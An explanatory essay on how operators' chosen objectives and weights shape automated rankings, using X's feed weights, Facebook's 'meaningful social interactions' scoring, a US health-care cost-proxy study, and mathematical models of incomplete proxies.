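# How operator-specified objectives shape automated ranking and prioritisation systems

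## What does an operator specify, and how does it become a ranking?

Automated ranking systems put items in order when there are more of them than anyone can look at or deal with. A social network has thousands of recent posts for each person but room for only a few dozen. A shop has more products than fit on a page. Hospitals, support desks and software teams have more patients, tickets and bug reports than their staff can handle at once. The system gives each item a numerical score and sorts the items by score.

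Many social networks once showed the newest posts first or followed some other rule. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 to ranking posts by how likely a user was to react to them, and Reddit did the same in 2021. Most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly this way, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a one-day workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and it is one of the few places where people who build these systems have described them together.

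The operator is the company, agency or team that runs a ranking system and decides what it should favour. The product is the service built around the ranking, such as a feed, shop or support desk. The objective is whatever the operator sets the system to increase, which may be a company goal such as revenue, a figure that has to improve in a test, or a formula.

That formula is the value function. It combines several signals, which are quantities the operator measures or predicts about an item, into the single score. Many signals concern engagement, meaning a user's actions on an item, such as a click, a comment, a share or time spent viewing. Others measure qualities of the item that don't depend on who is viewing it, such as informativeness or toxicity. Operators also ask small samples of users whether a particular post was worth their time, then train models to predict how everyone else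 would have answered.

Very few of these signals are what the operator cares about. A shop that wants satisfied customers, for example, counts purchases as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target. Some newer systems replace numerical weights with a rubric, a list of criteria that the operator writes in words and a language model uses to score the items.

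Feeds, search engines, triage queues and task backlogs all fit this description. Search also has a query, so one signal is how well a page matches it. In a hospital queue, the signals might be the chance that a patient gets worse within hours and the time that patient has already waited. In a software backlog, they might be the number of users a bug affects and the days a fix would take. Staff may enter some of these numbers by hand, but somebody still has to decide how many minutes of waiting count as much as one more point of medical risk. A patient at the bottom of a queue waits longer, while a post at the bottom of a feed usually never appears.

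### From candidates to an ordering

Feeds are the best public example of how an operator's objectives become a ranking, because two large operators have described how theirs work. In January 2026, X released code and documentation for its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't. The feed works in five steps.

The system first gathers candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches all other posts. It represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's, a process engineers call retrieval. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors the user has blocked or muted.

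Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each post. These actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post. X built the model so that a post's predictions, and therefore its score, do not depend on the other posts in the batch.

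The third step is the value function, which for X is a weighted sum:

score(user, post) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is a prediction about this user and this post. Each w is a weight that X chose, positive for actions such as likes and negative for actions such as reports. The model learns to make the predictions from past behaviour, but that behaviour does not determine the weights.

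In the fourth step, the system adjusts the scores, for example by marking down an author's second and third posts so that one account does not fill the screen. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list, and runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

Meta describes Facebook's Feed in similar terms. The system collects posts, removes those that its moderators or classifiers have flagged for breaking the rules, and uses thousands of inputs to predict what a person will find interesting. One of the predictions in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* is how long the person will spend looking at a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that the core of a value function is typically a weighted sum like X's, but that the full version often has hundreds of further terms and weights that change with context.

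### Three posts and three winners

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a feed has three candidate posts, and for each one the model separately predicts how likely a given user is to click on it, comment on it, or call it "worth my time" if asked.

| Post | Click | Comment | Worth my time | Score with weights (1, 0, 0) | Score with weights (1, 10, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0, 1) |
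|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.2 | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.40 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.22 | **0.82** |

If the operator counts only clicks, A ranks first. If it also counts comments, at ten times the weight of a click, B ranks first with a score of 0.10 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.90. If it gives clicks and "worth my time" equal weight, C ranks first. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in all three cases, so the rankings differ only because of the operator's weights.

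With clicks at weight 1 and surveys at 0, B overtakes A once the weight on comments passes 0.20 / 0.06, or about 3.3. Below that, A stays on top, just as it would if comments had no weight. Doubling all the weights doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

The example starts with three candidates, but in practice an earlier step, retrieval, chooses them. Suppose retrieval keeps only the two posts most likely to be clicked, A and C. Even if the operator then weights a comment at ten times a click, A will still rank first, because B, the post that people would have commented on, never reached the value function.

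### The weights X uses

The January 2026 documentation gives X's formula without the numbers. Antipov (2026) reports that X added them on 13 August, in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), an article on a Russian security news site. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gives values that match after rounding.

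| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count likes or reports a post has already received. A mistaken claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a note the next day to correct it. Antipov adds that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. A rare action needs a huge weight to affect the order at all, so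 the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much its action shapes a typical feed.

X also pursues its aims through adjustments made after the sum, which the table doesn't show. In the August configuration, a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. Repeated posts by one author lose progressively more of their score, but keep at least 25%. A boost for little-known authors can lift a post towards roughly fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a final step separates similar posts. With these adjustments, X gives up some predicted engagement for variety.

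Weights can also depend on who is posting. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes a bonus of 15 that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the author and viewer follow each other and the post is an original one. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the reason in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*: angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, and the reply prediction was the largest contributor. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but if the developer's reading is right, it added 15 to the reply weight, making it four times as large.

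So the weights are public, with two reservations. The first is that they go out of date. Twitter had already published a formula with weights in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted then that platforms often tweak such numbers. The August values have changed too. Mick, who follows each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by late 2026 a like had gone from 0.5 to 0.708 and "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. The penalty grew relative to the weight for copying a link, which Mick still puts at 20, but shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 to 1 in August to about 79 to 1. Whether X now punishes unwanted posts more therefore depends on which weight the penalty is compared with.

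The other reservation is that a post's score depends on X's predictions as well as the weights. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has kept private the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The release also omits the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code. An outsider can therefore look up how much weight X gives a predicted reply, but can't work out which posts X predicts people will reply to.

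### Retrieval and ranking can pursue different things

In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two new models for its pipeline. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read all the way through, and a ranking model that better predicts how long a person will spend viewing a post.

Viewing time and completion can favour different posts, though they sound like one aim. A long thread that most readers abandon halfway, after a minute and a half, does well on viewing time and badly on completion, while a two-line joke does the reverse. If retrieval favours completion, the thread may never become a candidate for people who don't follow its author, however highly the ranking model would have scored it. Followers could still see it if posts from accounts they follow still arrive by the separate route that X described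 in January. The strangers' posts at the top of the feed would then be those with the longest predicted viewing time among posts that people tend to finish, a result that neither model's objective describes by itself.

It is unknown how much any of this has changed the feed. X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have beside likes, replies and reposts, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that Musk's announcement doesn't establish a full rollout or the removal of any existing signal. It isn't clear that the ranking objective changed either, because JOPR found that the value function in the August code already gave each predicted second of viewing time a weight of 0.004. A more accurate prediction multiplied by the same weight would reorder the feed even though X was rewarding the same thing as before. The retrieval change is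 different because X chose what to train the model to find.

### Four levels of objective

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement" or "maximises time spent". Cunningham and colleagues argue that this can mean four different things, because operators set objectives at four levels.

The topline objective is the highest level, a total that a team or a whole company takes as its goal, such as revenue or the number of people who use the product each day. The holdback objective is the next level down. The operator keeps new features from a group of users, typically for six to twelve months, and judges a team by the difference between that group and everyone else. Below that, the operator uses the launch objective to decide whether a single change goes live, based on an experiment that usually runs for one or two weeks. The value function objective is the lowest level and consists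 of the predictions and weights that order the items.

The claim that X maximises time spent is plausible for its topline metric but at most partly true of its value function. Alongside the October announcement, Musk posted a chart of daily "user active seconds" and celebrated its growth, though Tom's Guide notes that nobody has independently verified the figures. In the August code, predicted viewing time was one of about sixty predictions in the value function by JOPR's count, along with replies, follows and copied links. X has not made public what it requires of its long-run comparisons or launch tests.

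The same change can also score badly at one level and well at another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account from inside YouTube of the company demoting videos that its classifier labelled trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. YouTube would probably have rejected the change if it had relied on a two-week launch test of watch time.

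An operator also can't simply copy its topline goal into the formula. Many operators care most about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. But retention is measured per person, while the value function scores one post at a time, so the operator has to find things about a post that predict whether the person returns. The workshop participants considered this a hard statistical problem. Experiments give cleaner estimates, but each one has to be large and long, so an operator can try only a few of the possible sets of weights. Records of past behaviour are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that the records don't capture, which biases the estimates. The participants knew of no agreed best practice, so an operator has to decide partly by judgement how much weight to give a comment.

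## How does a vague aim turn into the wrong target?

Operators usually start with a vague aim, such as making a feed "meaningful", reaching patients "in need" through a care programme, or answering "urgent" support tickets first. These words can't go into a weighted sum, so someone picks a measure to represent the aim, a model learns to predict that measure, and the prediction enters the score.

On the support desk, a ticket might count as urgent because the customer ticked a box saying so, because the fault affects many people, or because a contract sets a deadline. Each measure is sensible, but a ticket that ranks near the top by one may rank near the bottom by another. "Urgent" is therefore a vague specification, meaning a criterion that several different measures would satisfy. (An incomplete specification, by contrast, omits something that matters.) If the operator chooses the tick-box,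 the system sorts only by ticks, even after customers learn that ticking the box gets a faster reply.

If one could put the aim on the same scale as the measure, each item's score would break down like this:

score = aim + (measure − aim) + (prediction − measure)

The last bracket is the prediction error. Engineers check it routinely, and it tends to shrink with more data and better models. The middle bracket is the gap between the measure and the aim. Training doesn't reduce that gap, because the training data contain only the measure. If the gap is random, it adds noise to the ranking, but if it is regularly larger for one kind of item or person, it moves that kind up or down every time.

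### Checking a measure against the concept

Social scientists have long faced this problem with concepts such as intelligence and political ideology, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposed applying social scientists' methods to computer systems. The paper calls such a concept a construct, and construct validity is whether a measure captures it.

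Reliability is a separate question of whether measuring the same thing twice gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A formula based on his students' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same ideas to language models that grade text, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. A perfectly repeatable measure can therefore still be consistently too high or too low.

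Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven tests.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Measuring social status by income puts a chief executive above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the concept, and only the concept? | Income misses the status of a wealthy artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | A teacher scored badly on a formula despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
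| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | A status measure that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the formula? | Height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers believe about the concept? | People of lower status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test |

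None of the tests has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that the operator has to argue for. They also warn that agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree with other tools that count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

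Some concepts have several conflicting meanings that no single measure can capture. For these, Jacobs and Wallach advise stating which meaning the measure represents. Their advice seems well suited to the word "meaningful".

### How Facebook measured "meaningful"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave. Teams never established why the numbers had fallen, though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

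In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming content was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The phrase covered two aims, improving people's well-being and getting them to comment and post more again, and a measure could serve one without the other.

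Staff had just over a month to build the measure, according to Metz's CNN article about the internal notes, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

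Staff also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments. From these they estimated how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The estimates are useful for getting people to post more, but they are little help in judging whether an interaction is meaningful, since an insult can draw a reply as readily as a compliment.

The resulting scale gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Metz reports 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for a reply to an invite and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members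 of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These points have some face validity, since a comment takes more effort than a like and the multipliers reflect what respondents said about who matters to them. Their content validity is weaker, because the scale counted a comment's words but ignored their meaning. Five words of abuse from a stranger earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), nine times the base value of a like. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note mentioned no survey of what people's posts and comments contained.

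The same click could also mean different things to different people. A Facebook employee wrote in 2019 that users in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. Zuckerberg once suggested that users click "angry" to show they disliked something, although the ranking system counted the click in favour of showing more such posts.

### What Facebook's staff found

MSI did well at reviving interaction. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that people spent more time looking at their feeds in 2018. The figures may cover different periods or different parts of Facebook, and neither article resolves the difference.

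The gains were not universal. By April 2018, staff had found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, they had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer worked as a way to increase visits.

The evidence on meaning was more mixed. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new scale rewarded.

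In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and animal articles struggled. His example was a post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. The MSI scale counted an argument as meaningful interaction if the comments were long enough.

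Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook researcher's analysis that November gave his complaint some support. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The analysis did not establish how much of this association MSI had caused.

### Changing the weights

A poor proxy can be slow to replace, as the dispute over Facebook's angry reaction shows. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation, that Facebook had valued each of its five new emoji reactions at five likes since 2017, before MSI. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, one employee asked whether this would fill feeds with controversial posts. A colleague replied that it was possible.

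Facebook reduced the value of every reaction to four likes in 2018. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality political news, toxic political posts and health misinformation. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. Further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2 likes.

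Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. This is the best evidence that the old weight did harm and brought the company little benefit. However, Facebook changed other weights around the same time, and Merrill and Oremus don't describe how the data scientists separated the effects.

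Facebook's ranking also included "downstream MSI", which boosted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant judging a repair to MSI by its effect on MSI. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

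Staff could also demote particular posts, but this sometimes failed because scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and a post with that score stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

### Separating the findings from the headlines

The weights, the staff's findings and the later cuts come from Facebook's own documents, but the ranking change's effect on politics is less certain. In a 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain also said that attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are useful evidence of how the parties saw their incentives, but they come from campaigners explaining their own conduct.

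Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues. The rise came in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes could have caused much of it regardless of Facebook's ranking. Neither they nor Merrill and Oremus describe an experiment measuring whether MSI made people or politics angrier.

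Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out the "angry" reaction even though Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" far more often. A 2020 document put the weekly counts at 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At five points each, "love" would have earned about 55 billion points and "angry" about 2 billion, less than 2% of the points from all three reactions.

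The critics are right about Facebook as a whole, but anger was concentrated on certain posts, so a political page could benefit from an angry audience without outscoring every other post on Facebook. The documents, as Merrill and Oremus describe them, do not fully support the Post's claim that Facebook "systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform", because they contain no figure for how much extra bad content the weight put in front of people.

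Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone defended the company by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before social media, and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. He was answering a broader charge than the one in most of the documents. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had done substantial research, had tested several versions before launch, and had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to detect and limit this. Backstrom's point is fair, but the scale would have rewarded a sincere quarrel between strangers even if nobody had been trying to exploit it.

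### Ranking patients by cost

In the US health-care case, researchers could compare the measure directly with the aim. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest care needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

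Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, objective and scores, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

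The researchers used medical records to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at any given score.

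The software predicted costs well, however. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the predictions against actual costs would have revealed little sign of racial bias.

The error came from the link between illness and spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, that some doctors treat Black patients differently, and that many Black patients trust the health system less. People who need care but don't get it have lower costs in the claims data, and a model that predicts cost more accurately reproduces that pattern more closely.

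To estimate how the gap affected the programme, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted increase comes from swapping patients based on the illnesses they turned out to have, so it is not the result one would get by training the software on a different target.

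They tested that separately by training three new models in the same way and on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the outcome each model learned to predict. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
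| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The selected patients then accounted for 12.1% of total costs, down from 16.5%, which would be a drawback for an operator that cared only about total spending. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the two models select patients with similar shares of avoidable costs, 18.2% for the chronic conditions model and 18.7% for the cost model.

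Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. They kept the rest of the method the same and again left race out of the data. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

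### What later researchers made of the cost label

Jacobs and Wallach tried out their tests on this case. Ranking by cost fails on discriminant validity because the scores also reflect access to care. It fails on predictive validity because patients with equal predicted costs differ in health, and on consequential validity because the programme widens an existing health gap. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now lists the problem as "label bias" and has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes.

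*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more sceptical of such tests, arguing that a conventional validity check would have approved the software. The disagreement depends on the concept being tested. Cost is a good measure of how much care patients use, so a reviewer testing for use would have found little wrong. Jacobs and Wallach reached the opposite verdict because they took need as the concept, as the programme did. A validity test therefore can't help an operator that has already let the measure replace the aim.

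### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The health-care study shows directly that a ranking can be wrong even when the predictions behind it are accurate. Nobody has published similar figures for Facebook, but the problems its staff described did not depend on bad predictions. A model that predicted every comment correctly would have placed angry arguments near the top of the feed even more reliably.

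The wrong target was easier to notice at the hospital than at Facebook, because the hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the scores. Facebook had no equivalent record of whether an interaction had been meaningful. Its closest substitute was users' survey answers, which began to look bad within months of the launch.

The health and Facebook cases also differ in how people responded. The gap between cost and need came from how the health system already treated patients, not from patients changing their behaviour to raise their scores. Publishers and political parties could see which posts were spreading on Facebook and write more like them. The ranking therefore changed the behaviour it was measuring, and a proxy that passed every test in December 2017 could still have failed by the end of 2018.

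### What makes a proxy tolerable

Every aim needs some proxy, and critics can find a gap in any of them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health. They even call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money and cost was the usual target across the industry. Leaving the ranking to staff wouldn't avoid the problem, because a nurse who sorts patients by how ill they look is also using a proxy.

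The pattern of the gap between a measure and its aim matters more than the gap's size. Suppose a hospital's measure of need is often wrong, but is too high as often as it is too low for every group of patients. Some people will lose places they should have had, but no group will lose them consistently. Cost was a worse measure because its errors consistently disadvantaged the same group of patients. An operator can look for such a pattern by taking items or people with equal scores and comparing them on a separate measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

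The check has to cover the part of the ranking that people use. Predictions of cost and of illness are highly correlated across all patients, but the programme automatically identifies only the top 3%, and at that level ranking by cost selects noticeably different people from ranking by illness. Similarly, a correlation between comments and satisfaction across millions of posts matters little if it doesn't hold among the few dozen that each person sees in their feed.

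Operators also need to recheck a proxy after launch, especially when the people who produce the items can influence it. They can keep comparing it with something they trust more, such as survey answers, and the anchor-variable method uses one trusted signal as the standard for judging the others. The comparison helps only if the operator is willing to act on it. Facebook had its data scientists' findings about the angry reaction in 2019 but did not remove the reaction's weight until September 2020.

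Whether a proxy is tolerable depends on the alternatives. The health-care manufacturer's new index still left 7,758 excess conditions, so it was also an imperfect measure of need. But it used the same data and training process as the old one and removed most of the error. Once an operator knows it could make such a change, the fact that every measure is imperfect is no longer much of a reason to keep the old one.

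## What happens when the specification leaves out something that matters?

The health system that ranked patients by cost had a clear aim but measured it badly. A ranking can also be poor when the operator measures every specified factor well but leaves out one that matters. For example, a support desk might sort tickets by how many people a fault affects and by the size of the customer's contract. Both numbers may be accurate, but a small customer with a minor fault could wait for months because the ranking ignores waiting time.

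Some omissions are probably unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give to AI systems with contracts, which are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. People who sign an incomplete contract can rely on laws and customs to fill the gaps. A value function has no such fallback, so it gives no weight to a consideration that its formula leaves out.

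A consideration can also be included in the formula and still have little effect on the result. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. One version predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better, and another responds much better to hazards. Because hazards are rare, the first version can get the better average score even though it is far more dangerous.

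### A model of the missing attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when an omission like this does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and true utility U rises with each of them. The person gives a machine the job of improving the world but can describe only some of the attributes to it. The machine therefore maximises a proxy that rises with each described attribute and ignores the rest.

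Because resources are limited, a constraint rules out some combinations of attributes, and raising any one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, because the proxy doesn't include it. This frees resources that the machine can spend on an attribute the proxy does include, which raises the proxy, so the process has not yet settled.

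The machine needs no hostility towards the omitted attribute for this to happen. It only has to make every exchange that raises its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers specify only revenue and quality. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the machine optimises for the two specified attributes, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing eventually happens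 whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Splitting the resources equally among revenue, quality, diversity and well-being gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and quality can rise only to about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1.

### A worked example

A case with two attributes shows the turning point. Let true utility be

U = √x₁ + √x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 10

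and let the proxy count only x₁. The square roots mean that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before.

| x₁ (measured) | x₂ (omitted) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving the first unit from x₂ to x₁ raises true utility, adding 0.41 and taking away 0.17. Further moves continue to raise it until the two attributes are equal. After that, each move lowers true utility, and the last lowers it most, adding 0.16 and taking away 1.00. The proxy score rises by one with every move.

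An operator that tested this proxy while x₁ was rising from 1 to 5 would conclude that it worked, and would be right about that range. But the proxy score doesn't show where the benefit ends. To find that point, the operator would need to measure x₂ or overall utility, and it may have left x₂ out because it couldn't measure either.

### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in the example, together with some technical requirements, are one way to meet this condition.

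The square-root example falls outside this stronger result, because its attributes stop at zero and its utility can't drop below 3.16 while the whole budget is in use. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth similarly objects that the theorem shows what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall low enough, which may not be possible in a particular case. He also thinks the theorem's condition excludes too much, because it rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. Pursuing a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

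His replacement is easier to check against a real system. If some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, then maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. The square-root example meets this condition if it starts at (1, 9), because the best achievable value with x₂ at zero is 3.16, less than the initial 4.00.

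Whether an incomplete objective makes things worse overall can depend on the starting point. Neth considers a world in which people care equally about happiness and beauty, and the constraint is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If the world began with 3 of each, total utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, total utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because the world had enough unused capacity for the gain in happiness to outweigh the loss of beauty. An objective that also counted beauty would have improved it more.

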